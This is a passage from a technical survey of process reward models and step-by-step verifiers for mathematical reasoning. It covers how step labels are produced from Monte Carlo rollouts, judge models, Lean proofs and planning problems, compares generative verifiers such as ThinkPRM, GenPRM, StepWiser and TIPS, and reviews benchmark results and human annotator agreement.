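| Source of labels | Training examples | Grade-school F1 | Competition (MATH) F1 | OlympiadBench F1 | Omni-MATH F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, public data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judging model, Qwen data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
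| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best average with the fewest examples, but the problems and solutions also differed, so the gap isn't due only to the labels. PRM800K and one part of ProcessBench both use MATH problems, but the PRM trained on PRM800K also led on both olympiad sets, which it had not seen in training.

The two middle rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same solutions. Monte Carlo labels were better for grade-school problems, and the judge's labels were much better for olympiad problems. This fits the account of Monte Carlo noise above, since when a completer often fails even after a sound step, its failures don't distinguish sound steps from false ones. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels located 12% of the errors and passed 54% of the sound solutions. The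 PRM trained on the judge's labels located 22% and passed 95%, which suggests that the judge's usual mistake was to miss errors.

The ranking changed when the PRMs were used to pick the best of eight solutions, judged by the final answer. The PRM trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels did best at 65.9%, only a point above the one trained on human labels (64.9%). This fits the fact that Monte Carlo labels estimate how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, rather than whether the step itself is correct.

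Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods. They kept a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this smaller set did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels.

After filtering, hard labels worked clearly better than soft ones. Before filtering, the two had differed little, which the team attributed to noise. They argue that a step is either correct or not, and that a soft label of, say, 0.6 on a correct step blurs the distinction. Luo and colleagues had found the opposite with their unfiltered labels. A PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of test steps correctly, and one trained on hard labels classified 63.3% correctly.

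The Qwen team also tried requiring more successes before counting a step as correct. Results got worse as the threshold rose from one success in eight completions to seven, so they recommend accepting a step if any completion succeeds. The rule of Sun and colleagues often requires more than one success, but it adjusts the threshold to the difficulty of the problem. The Qwen team applied the same threshold to every problem, so raising it would reject many sound steps on hard problems.

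The final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on a larger filtered dataset, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. The judge itself scored only 61.2 when asked to find the errors directly. The PRM's score therefore can't come entirely from a large model passing its error-finding skill to a smaller one, which is how Ding and colleagues describe this kind of training. Filtering probably removed many of the judge's mistakes, but it can't remove mistakes that both methods make. If the judge overlooks the false identity in the cos 630° solution and all eight completions reach 90, both methods find no error, and the solution stays in the data labeled as correct.

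### Labels from the Lean proof language

Lean is a formal language for mathematics with a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The large computer-checked proofs of 2026, such as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, are the extreme case of step checking because every step is formal. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to label proofs written in ordinary English, which have no final answer for a completer to reach.

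The dataset starts from about 17,800 theorems already stated in Lean. A Claude model writes each step of a proof twice, once in English and once in Lean. The model gets no feedback from Lean, because it would then correct its mistakes, and the dataset has to include incorrect steps. Lean checks the formal steps in order. All steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and everything after it count as incorrect.

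A formal step can also fail because of bad syntax or a misused command, even when the mathematics is right. A second model call therefore uses Lean's error message to classify the failure. It can try once to repair a syntax error. If the proof passes, the same call checks whether the English and the Lean express the same mathematics. After filtering, the dataset has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, and 4,264 of the proofs contain an error.

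The labels for correct steps seem much more reliable than those for incorrect ones. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 look for errors in a sample of proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect. In a second audit, it judged most of the failed steps involving Lean commands or theorem names to be mathematically sound. The team removed all proofs whose first failure was of this kind, about a third of those labeled incorrect. Even in the two largest classes that remained, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, Claude considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound.

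The team thinks most of these were good steps that failed in Lean for formal reasons. But the auditor may also have been too lenient. In one proof from the team's test set, a sentence claims that an induction produces the required number of pairs, without showing how. Lean's check failed there, but Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted the whole proof, and Opus 5, the model used in the audits, objected only to the next step.

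Lean also accepts the word "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing argument, and the team found one training proof that contained it but was labeled "correct". So the check is exact only for the formal text. The English label also depends on how well the formal version matches the English one and how a model interprets each failure.

To test the labels, the team trained two copies of Qwen3-4B to reason in writing before marking each step, one on LeanPRM and the other on PRM800K. After the same number of training updates, the LeanPRM version did better on four of five benchmarks. It led by 9.7 points on Hard2Verify, which tests difficult proofs, and by 9.4 points on a set of human-graded solutions to olympiad problems. The team did not train a model on the same proofs with labels from a judging model, so it can't separate the gain due to Lean from the gain due to practice on proofs.

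On ProcessBench, the LeanPRM version scored 74.9 and the PRM800K version 83.0. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of this gap arises because LeanPRM and ProcessBench define an error differently. LeanPRM marks the first *unjustified* step, one the text does not adequately support, while ProcessBench marks the first *invalid* step. In ProcessBench, a missing justification counts as an error only if it affects the solution's validity.

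Suppose a solver correctly replaces cos 568° with cos 152° without explanation, then makes an arithmetic slip two lines later. Under LeanPRM's convention, the first error could be the unexplained step, while under ProcessBench's it would be the slip. A checker trained on LeanPRM's convention would then be marked wrong on ProcessBench for flagging the unexplained step, even if its assessment of the mathematics were correct.

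The team has not tested how much of the gap this explains. In a separate, longer training run, the number of flags before the first error marked in the benchmark rose from 158 to 236 to 379. That fits the explanation, but the training data changed after the first measurement, and early flags could also be false alarms. Reading them would show how many fall on steps that are true but unjustified.

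### Labels from planning problems

Planning problems also allow exact labels. In these problems, an agent must get from a starting state to a goal through a series of actions, for example by restacking blocks or pushing boxes around a warehouse. A formal description specifies when each action is possible and what it changes, so a program can work out the result of any action.

Pisano and Navigli generated 14,714 problems of 11 types. At each point in a problem, their program samples random actions, and a planner that always finds a shortest solution determines how good each one is. The program then turns the action into an English sentence and gives it one of five labels:

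| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The action is impossible in the current state |
| 0.25 | The action is possible, but the goal is then out of reach |
| 0.5 | The agent will have to return to an earlier state |
| 0.75 | The action is valid but not part of any shortest solution |
| 1 | The action is part of a shortest solution |

This produced 984,974 labelled steps on ordinary processors, without any human labelling or sampling from a language model. The labels follow the rules exactly, but they mix correctness with progress. An impossible action is an error in the same sense as the false identity. Pushing a box into a corner where it gets stuck is a legal move with bad consequences, so its label of 0.25 is closer to a Monte Carlo label, except that the planner computes the outcome instead of estimating it. A valid detour gets less than the full score even though it contains no mistake.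 Most labels are 0, 0.5 or 1 because few of the problem types allow an agent to get permanently stuck.

The sentences come from templates and don't read like a model's own reasoning, so Pisano and Navigli mainly use the data as a supplement. Adding it to the Monte Carlo labels from *Math-Shepherd* raised a PRM's average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.0. Adding it to PRM800K gave a smaller gain, from 60.6 to 62.9, and the Qwen team's filtered PRM barely changed, from 73.5 to 73.6.

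The gains were more consistent outside mathematics. On a benchmark of subjects such as biology, medicine and logic, training with the planning data raised the average F1 of the same three PRMs from 4.6 to 18.4, from 27.6 to 33.5 and from 28.2 to 31.8. The team read 100 examples and found that the PRMs trained with planning data were better at catching invalid assumptions and constraints that were not in the problem. They suggest that training a PRM to check whether an action is possible also helps it check whether a step's conditions hold.

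## Do checkers judge better when they reason before scoring?

A scoring PRM scores a step in a single pass, while a *generative verifier* writes out its reasoning about the step before giving a verdict. QwQ-32B-Preview worked this way on the cosine solution, where it tested the false identity on a specific angle before rejecting it.

A checker that answers in text doesn't necessarily reason before it scores. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains three checkers that answer in text. The first gives a verdict on the final answer, the second gives a bare label for each step, and the third writes a rationale before each label. Only the third reasons about a step before judging it. Users can still get a step score from it by taking the probability of "Yes" after the rationale.

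There is good reason to expect reasoning before scoring to help, because it lets a checker spend more computation on harder steps. A scoring PRM uses about the same amount on a step that restates the question as on one that asserts a doubtful identity, while a generative verifier can write a sentence about the first and a page about the second. A generative verifier can also judge the same step several times and take a vote, which wouldn't help a scoring PRM because it normally gives the same score every time.

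### ThinkPRM: a thousand model critiques

Reasoning models do not check steps reliably without some training for the task. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, prompted several open models to critique solutions from the two olympiad parts of ProcessBench. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, gave no usable verdict in 13% of its critiques on one part and 19% on the other. Some critiques looped until they hit the length limit, and others solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution.

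The team's remedy, ThinkPRM, needs very little data. They had a larger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, critique solutions from PRM800K, and kept a critique only if it had the right format, was at most 4,096 tokens long and agreed with the human label on every step. The final 1,000 critiques cover about 8,000 step labels, or roughly 1% of PRM800K. Fine-tuning the 14B model on them took an hour and a half on one GPU and cut the share of unusable verdicts to about 2%.

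ThinkPRM's F1 score was up to 8 points higher than that of a scoring PRM trained from the same base model on all 712,000 labels in the training set.

ThinkPRM-14B scored 87.3 and 85.7 on the two olympiad parts, up from 72.8 and 67.8 before training. But these scores seem to measure only whether the model correctly judged the whole solution right or wrong. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.9 and 52.9 for the same model on the benchmark's standard task, locating the first error. A checker can often tell that a solution is wrong without finding the error.

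Because ThinkPRM writes its verdicts in order, marking one step as wrong makes it more likely to mark later steps as wrong too. This does no harm when only the first error counts, but it could matter for long traces in which later steps correct earlier mistakes.

### GenPRM: adding code

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the verifier write an analysis of each step and a short Python program to test it. Software runs the program, and the verifier reads the output before judging the step. For the false identity, the program could compute cos 208° and cos(−28°) and show that their signs differ.

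The training labels start as Monte Carlo estimates for solutions to problems from the MATH training set, with 32 to 128 completions per step. The team then converts them to *relative progress*:

P = (success rate after the step) / (success rate before the step).

A step counts as correct if P is at least 0.8. A similar rule from Sun and colleagues divides by the success rate from scratch and has a threshold of 0.5. With one more recovery, the false identity would have passed at 0.5 but still failed at 0.8. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1 lowered F1 from 75.2 to 72.3, below the 73.2 from ordinary hard labels, possibly because success rates often dip by chance after a sound step.

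QwQ-32B then wrote the analyses and programs. The team discarded every solution where a judging model disagreed with the relative-progress labels, which removed about half and left 23,000 examples.

GenPRM's 7-billion-parameter base model scored 60.0 on ProcessBench when trained on the same labels to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately. GenPRM scored 75.2 with one critique per step and 80.5 with a vote over eight. Most of the gain came from the written analysis. With eight votes, a version trained only on analyses scored 78.8, and one trained only on programs scored 69.6.

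This comparison probably overstates the benefit of reasoning, because GenPRM was trained on QwQ-32B's full critiques, while the direct version was trained only on the labels. QwQ-32B itself scores 83.7 on the benchmark, so some of the improvement may come from imitating a larger model.

### StepWiser: learning from its own critiques

*StepWiser* avoids this problem because its judge learns from its own critiques. It trains the judge with *reinforcement learning*, which samples responses from a model and makes the rewarded ones more likely. The judge reads the problem, the earlier chunks of the solution and one new chunk, then writes an analysis that ends with "Positive" or "Negative". The reward is 1 if this verdict matches the chunk's Monte Carlo label and 0 otherwise. The judge writes four responses for each chunk, and training makes those above the group's average reward more likely and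 those below it less likely.

The labels came from solutions to 40,000 problems, with 16 completions from each chunk. Labelling took about 14 days on eight GPUs, and reinforcement learning took another five days.

The team tried three labelling rules, which disagree about the cosine solution:

- The ordinary hard label accepts the false identity and first rejects step 4.
- A ratio rule like GenPRM's rejects the identity itself.
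- The third rule takes the success rate after a step and adjusts it for how much the step changed the chance that at least one of four attempts would succeed. It first rejects step 3.

The 7B judge scored 53.8 with the hard labels, 60.5 with the ratio rule and 61.9 with the third rule. A scoring model trained on the same labels as the best judge reached 39.7.

That gap reflects both the judge's reasoning and its reinforcement learning. The team used the ratio labels to separate the two effects. An ordinary scoring model scored 35.7, a model that learned by reinforcement but answered immediately scored 47.9, and the full judge scored 60.5, so each change added about 12 points. With a 1.5B model, the three scores were 24.1, 34.3 and 36.2. Reasoning added only about two points there, because a checker gains little from writing arguments if it can't write good ones.

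### TIPS: rewarding only the final verdict

TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), which Fan and colleagues released in September 2026, trains a verifier without step labels. It uses 3,200 solutions to MATH problems, each labelled for whether its final answer is right. The verifier reasons in writing, labels every step and then judges the final answer. It gets a reward of 1 if that last judgement is correct and 0 otherwise. As in StepWiser, training compares several responses to the same input. Based on that comparison, it raises or lowers the probability of every token in a response, including the step labels.

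Suppose the verifier writes two responses to the cosine solution. In one, it tests the identity, finds the wrong sign, marks step 2 and everything after it as wrong, and correctly rejects the answer 28. In the other, it accepts every step and the answer. Only the first response earns a reward, so training makes that whole response more likely, including the test of the identity and the label on step 2.

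The table shows what different kinds of training did to one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Training | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| None, only a prompt asking for a critique | 63.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on solving problems | 62.8 |
| Scoring model, Monte Carlo labels (SCAN) | 61.7 |
| Scoring model, 197,000 outcome labels (AutoPSV, an older method) | 45.3 |
| TIPS without written reasoning | 48.2 |
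| TIPS | 77.7 |

A related model that reasons at greater length improved from 60.3 to 85.2 with TIPS. It scored higher than GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude 4.7 Opus (79.3), which the team only prompted, but lower than o1-mini (87.9), an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024.

Better problem-solving doesn't explain the improvement in checking. TIPS left the Instruct model's accuracy on AIME 2026 unchanged. Reinforcement learning on solving problems raised that accuracy from 53.3% to 55.8% but did not improve the model's checking.

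Better-formatted output may explain part of it. Before training, the longer-reasoning model scored lower on the grade-school problems (52.1) than on the harder competition problems (70.1), so weak mathematical ability doesn't seem to be the reason for the low score. The model may have had trouble giving usable verdicts, as the untrained models did in the ThinkPRM study.

### Why outcome rewards might improve step verdicts

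Fan and colleagues support the method with a result from information theory. Let D be whether the answer is right, Y the true step labels, R what the model has worked out from reading the solution, and Z its written reasoning. Let Pₑ be how often its final verdict is wrong. H measures uncertainty in bits, and H_b(Pₑ) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability Pₑ. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R).

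The left side is how much information the reasoning gives about which steps are correct. It must be large if the answer is hard to judge at first reading, the final verdicts are mostly right, and knowing the step labels would nearly settle whether the answer is right. Suppose the model's initial verdict is no better than a coin toss (1 bit of uncertainty), its final verdict is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about whether the answer is right. The reasoning must then give at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

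The evidence that TIPS improves error location comes from the experiments, because the bound doesn't establish it. The bound can never exceed one bit, since the answer is either right or wrong. Finding the first error in a five-step solution can take up to 2.6 bits, since there are six possibilities (five steps or no error). Reasoning that established only that there was a mistake somewhere could therefore satisfy the bound.

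In one of those experiments, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with TIPS. The model's judgements of final answers improved quickly, but its F1 on ProcessBench peaked early and then fell. The team thinks it learned a shortcut for spotting wrong solutions without checking the steps properly. A related model that had already learned to reason at length improved on both measures. The team suggests stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses start getting shorter.

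This may explain why earlier work favoured step labels over outcome rewards. The *StepWiser* team compared their judge with RL-TANGO, which learns only from final verdicts and scored 43.9, and concluded that step labels are a much richer signal. But RL-TANGO also started from a Qwen2.5-7B model. Khalifa and colleagues found that 128,000 critiques selected by final verdict alone produced a clearly worse verifier than 65,000 selected by step labels. But they fine-tuned a 1.5B model on a fixed set, so it learned from critiques that were right by luck and was never penalised for bad ones. None of these teams trained the same strong model with both kinds of reward, so step labels might still improve on TIPS.

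The row for TIPS without written reasoning is also weaker evidence that reasoning is essential than Fan and colleagues suggest. Without reasoning, the model gave almost the same response every time, so the training had nothing to compare, and F1 rose by only 0.7. StepWiser's judge gained 12 points from reinforcement learning without reasoning, after its developers took steps to keep the responses varied.

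TIPS helped less with AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. On a benchmark of agent transcripts, the share of first errors it located rose by an average of 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model. An agent often fails because of something it didn't do, such as a search it never ran, so a failed outcome may not mean that any step was faulty.

### Does the written argument support the verdict?

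ThinkPRM and GenPRM select critiques by their labels, and StepWiser and TIPS reward only verdicts, so none of these methods directly rewards a good argument. A verifier can therefore learn to reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

Fan and colleagues had two annotators with PhD-level training read the Instruct model's feedback on 60 ProcessBench solutions. The model located the first error correctly in 47, but its explanation was wrong in nine of those, or about one in five. The sample is small, and this was the weaker of their two main models, but someone who relies on the explanation to fix a solution is likely to be misled sometimes.

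A checker's reasoning can also be better than its verdict. Khalifa and colleagues give an example from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B before fine-tuning. The model flags several steps of a geometry solution as doubtful and calls a symmetry argument "hand-wavy", but then accepts the solution "with some reservations".

GenPRM's programs are partly an exception, because running them gives a result that the verifier did not write. Running the programs raised F1 from 64.2 to 69.6 for the version trained only on programs. But a program tests only what the verifier wrote it to test, which may not be the claim that matters.

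### What the reasoning costs

The TIPS model wrote about 1,800 tokens per solution in training, whereas a scoring PRM writes nothing.

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared the computation needed for scoring and critiquing on AIME 2025 problems, using checkers that judge whole solutions. Generating 32 solutions to a problem took about 24 minutes on one GPU. A scoring model with 1.5 billion parameters checked them in 1.7 seconds, while Heimdall, a generative verifier with 32 billion parameters, took 57 minutes to critique each one twice. Critiquing each solution once took about 76 times as many arithmetic operations as scoring it. Much of that gap is due to the difference in model size, so it overstates how much computation reasoning itself adds.

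The team could instead use the time spent on critiques to generate more solutions. With about 14 minutes per problem, they could generate and critique only one or two solutions, or generate and score 16. Choosing among the 16 by combining the scores with a vote over the answers was up to 15.3 percentage points more accurate than using critiques. The generative verifier was more accurate only with more than 22.5 minutes per problem. The vote was essential, because picking the highest-scoring of 32 solutions was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for majority voting without any checker.

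Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, removed the difference in size by using the same 8B model to write and check solutions. Their critiques were about twice as long as the solutions, so generating S solutions and critiquing each one V times costs

S × (1 + 2V),

where 1 is the cost of writing one solution. With 32 critiques each, every solution costs 65 times as much as it would without checking. The generative verifier needed eight times as much computation as majority voting to match it, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%. It helped most on hard problems, with relative gains of up to 30%.

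Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with step-by-step critiques. Majority voting was better on a small token budget, and GenPRM was better on a large one. TIPS is newer than the verifiers in these studies, and a more accurate verifier could beat majority voting at a smaller budget.

A plain scoring model is therefore still the better choice for screening many solutions quickly, or for guiding a model while it writes, when a long critique after every step would slow the model down. It also makes sense when the checker has to be very small, as StepWiser's 1.5B results show. Ranking solutions is another case for it, because ranking needs graded scores, and Khalifa and colleagues note that a generative verifier's scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1.

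Checking less often can reduce computation. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025), checking every four steps reached about the same peak accuracy on AIME problems as checking every step, and used noticeably less computation in several set-ups. A checker can also reason only about doubtful steps, but this is hard to do well. Dyve, a 14B model that chooses between a quick and a slow check for each step, scored 55.8 on ProcessBench in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, below the 60.0 of their 7B model that always answered immediately.

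## Where do step scores agree with human judgements?

Researchers usually test a step checker by comparing its verdicts with labels from human experts. The experts often disagree with one another, especially about where a faulty solution first goes wrong, so no checker can match all of them.

### How far experts agree with each other

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and made them pass an exam first. The annotators did not have to solve the problems, but they hesitated when they were unsure how a solution should go, so the team gave them the correct answer and a worked solution.

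Three annotators read each solution and identified the first error, or reported that there was none. If their verdicts differed, the team added a fourth annotator and, if needed, a fifth, until three agreed. The team discarded the solutions on which no three annotators agreed, about 30% of the total. The table shows how often the first three annotators agreed on the remaining 3,400 solutions.

| | Grade school (GSM8K) | Competition (MATH) | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
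|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty solutions | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| Sound solutions | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |

Faulty solutions leave more room for disagreement, because annotators who all think a solution is wrong can still choose different steps. The percentages also leave out the discarded solutions. With those included, the first three annotators agreed on only about 46% of the solutions they read.

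We can use these figures to roughly estimate how well a single expert would score on the benchmark. When a label took four or five annotators to settle, three of them had given the final verdict, which is 75% or 60% agreement. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the average annotator therefore matched the final label on about 83% of the faulty solutions and 94% of the sound ones, or 88 on the benchmark's F1 scale. The same calculation gives 90 for OlympiadBench, 92 for MATH and 94 for GSM8K, an average of 91 across the four sets.

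The estimates are biased upward because each annotator's own vote helped determine the label, and the data excludes the solutions that caused the most disagreement. The annotators also had a worked solution for comparison, which checkers don't get. A new expert without a worked solution would probably score below 91.

A checker that scores in the high 80s may therefore agree with the consensus about as well as another expert would. At that level, a difference of two or three points between checkers could come from doubtful labels. Zheng and colleagues accept that some labels may be wrong, particularly on olympiad problems. But the benchmark is easier than real use in one respect, because it contains few solutions that experts can't agree on.

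### Right answers with wrong steps

The team chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other three sets. The annotators then found errors in many of the solutions with right answers:

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a wrong step | 7 of 200 | 94 of 500 | 161 of 500 | 259 of 500 |
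| Share | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

The share rose with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no model was much worse than the rest. All were open Qwen and Llama models from 2024 or earlier, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

On Omni-MATH, about a third of the faulty solutions (259 of 759) end in the right answer. Fewer than 1% of solutions had a wrong answer but no error that the annotators could find, and the team removed those.

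### What an F1 score measures

The PRM from *Math-Shepherd* shows how ProcessBench's F1 works out in practice. It named the first error in 32.4% of the faulty GSM8K solutions, or 67 of 207, and passed 91.7% of the sound ones, or 177 of 193. Its score is

F1 = (2 × 32.4 × 91.7) / (32.4 + 91.7) = 47.9.

Even 32.4% needs to be compared with guessing, because a guess can easily be right when a solution has five steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) estimates that someone who knew only the positions of the steps could find the first error in about 19% of faulty ProcessBench solutions on GSM8K and MATH and 23% on Omni-MATH. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM located 18.0% of the errors on MATH and 14.2% on Omni-MATH, so it did no better than a guess based on position on these harder problems.

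That comparison is slightly unfair to the PRM because the PRM also had to decide whether the solution was faulty, while guessing a position assumes that it is. In the same study, two small general models asked to find the first wrong step in faulty solutions located about half of the errors on GSM8K and a third on Omni-MATH.

### Harder problems

In the original tests, on models from 2024, none of the PRMs released by other groups averaged above 42.1. Zheng and colleagues trained one on PRM800K that reached 56.5, but general models prompted as critics scored higher, with GPT-4o at 61.9, QwQ-32B-Preview at 71.5 and o1-mini at 87.9. The team concluded that PRMs generally lagged behind the best critic models and did worse as problems got harder.

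Newer PRMs have closed most of that gap. The highest 2026 score in the comparisons covered here is 85.2, from the small verifier Fan and colleagues trained with TIPS. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 80.1 for GPT-5.5, both prompted as critics with their reasoning modes on. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.8 for a 14B verifier that reads the whole solution before judging each step.

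| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | 89.8 | 84.6 | 74.1 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 85.3 | 82.9 | 75.7 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| GPRM (14B) | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
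| TIPS (4B) | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average annotator (estimate from above) | 94 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 91 |

Oddly, o1-mini, a model from 2024, still has the highest score. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may well beat it. The limit that the labels place on scores probably matters too, since o1-mini is only about three points below the average annotator's estimated score.

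The *Math-Shepherd* PRM's score falls by half between the easiest and hardest sets. GPT-5.4-Instruct's score falls by 21 points, TIPS's by 10, and the estimate for human annotators by 6. For the best checkers, much of the apparent effect of difficulty may therefore come from labels that were harder for people to agree on.

Checkers that fall short of the annotators on hard problems do so mostly by failing to locate errors. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini passed 91.7% of the sound solutions, close to the annotators' 94%, but located 74.8% of the errors, compared with their 83%. The tendency is extreme in weaker models such as Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, which passed 96.3% of the sound solutions but located only 19.0% of the errors.

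### Kinds of error

Two checkers with the same F1 can miss different kinds of mistakes. To measure which kinds a checker misses, Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to contain a chosen kind of error. Volunteers reviewed a tenth of the rewritten solutions and judged over 92% of the changes to be correct and reasonable. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps.

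A checker has to judge every step, not only find the first error. The score combines two F1 values of the more common kind, one for sound steps and one for wrong steps. The F1 for wrong steps combines *precision*, the share of flagged steps that are wrong, with *recall*, the share of wrong steps that the checker flags.

PRMBench sorts its tests into three groups. *Simplicity* covers steps that add nothing, *soundness* covers false or contradictory steps, and *sensitivity* covers missing conditions, subtle traps and unfamiliar but correct methods. The table compares human volunteers with the average of the 14 PRMs in the original study and with the 14B GPRM model.

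| Group | What the checker must do | People | PRMs in 2025 | GPRM (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Flag redundant steps | 80.2 | 50.5 | 69.5 |
| Simplicity | Flag circular reasoning | 81.7 | 52.9 | 64.8 |
| Soundness | Flag claims that contradict known facts | 84.8 | 61.5 | 80.3 |
| Soundness | Flag contradictions between steps | 85.0 | 58.1 | 76.1 |
| Soundness | Flag rules that hold elsewhere but not here | 81.3 | 56.3 | 75.4 |
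| Soundness | Flag false claims made with great confidence | 86.1 | 64.2 | 82.6 |
| Sensitivity | Notice a missing condition | 81.6 | 54.4 | 65.9 |
| Sensitivity | Notice a subtly altered statement | 82.1 | 59.5 | 75.2 |
| Sensitivity | Accept different correct solutions | 96.2 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| | Overall | 83.8 | 57.7 | 74.6 |

The false identity in the cosine solution came from applying a rule for sines, sin θ = sin(180° − θ), to cosines. On errors like this, where a model uses a valid rule in a case it doesn't cover, GPRM scores 75.4, about six points below people.

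GPRM comes closest to people when a step states something false. It is about four points behind them on factual errors and overconfident claims, but 17 points behind on circular reasoning, 16 on missing conditions and 11 on redundant steps. In the last three cases, each sentence can be true on its own, and the fault is in how the steps relate to each other or in something the solution leaves out.

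PRMs are probably weak on redundant steps partly because PRM800K's neutral and positive labels are usually merged. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* offers some evidence that finding errors and finding useless steps are separate skills. Having its PRM check for mathematical and consistency errors before scoring a step raised the average soundness score from 65.7 to 70.8 but lowered the score on redundant steps from 57.9 to 52.1.

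The solutions in the table's last test contain no errors, so a checker that accepts nearly everything scores very high on it. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, scored 100 on this test but only 52.6 overall. GPRM's 99.5 therefore doesn't mean that it recognises unfamiliar methods better than people do.

GPRM's overall score of 74.6 is a clear improvement on the best in the original study, which was 68.8, from an experimental reasoning version of Gemini 2.0. But some of the improvement may come from training on data similar to PRMBench's. GPRM was trained partly on solutions in which another model had inserted errors, and partly on PRM800K, which is also the source of PRMBench's solutions. On ProcessBench, where the errors occurred naturally in models' solutions, GPRM scores about nine points lower than TIPS.

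### Science and logic

Both of those benchmarks contain only mathematics. LSR-Ben covers four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Its team collected 3,595 solutions written by 15 different models. Each solution went to three annotators, who marked its first error. All annotators had bachelor's degrees, and those who checked science problems had theirs in the relevant subject. When the three disagreed, they read each other's reasons and could change their verdicts, for up to two rounds. The team discarded about 15% of the solutions, and all three annotators ended up agreeing on between 72% and 92% of the rest, depending on the field.

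The table gives F1 scores, calculated as in ProcessBench, for the best mathematical PRM in the study, a smaller PRM trained on many subjects, and the best general model with its reasoning mode on.

| Field | Average steps | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | VersaPRM (8B) | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 7.1 | 78.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 |
| Physics | 12.6 | 48.7 | 31.0 | 69.2 |
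| Chemistry | 13.4 | 40.8 | 22.4 | 56.5 |
| Biology | 13.7 | 33.6 | 44.3 | 62.8 |
| Computer science | 13.4 | 46.2 | 23.3 | 72.0 |
| Deductive logic | 21.1 | 36.7 | 11.3 | 50.1 |
| Inductive logic | 10.7 | 35.8 | 39.3 | 75.6 |
| Abductive logic (inferring causes) | 13.3 | 8.5 | 40.0 | 73.0 |
| Analogies | 16.6 | 49.4 | 54.2 | 52.5 |
| Mixed logic | 8.0 | 36.7 | 41.0 | 67.7 |
| Average outside mathematics | 13.7 | 37.4 | 34.1 | 64.4 |

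The mathematical PRM loses more than half its score outside mathematics, while Gemini loses about a quarter. Disputed labels are unlikely to explain such large drops, since the annotators mostly agreed by the end. Broader training data helps in some fields. VersaPRM has a ninth as many parameters as the mathematical PRM but does better in biology and in four of the five kinds of logic, counting analogies as one. It does not do better in deduction, and its average is slightly lower.

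The two kinds of checker also fail in different ways. In faulty solutions, the mathematical PRM missed the first error 57% of the time and flagged an earlier, sound step 17% of the time. GPT-5.5 with its reasoning mode off missed the first error 18% of the time and flagged too early 42% of the time. Some of those early flags may reflect a stricter standard for what a step must justify, as with the checker trained on LeanPRM.

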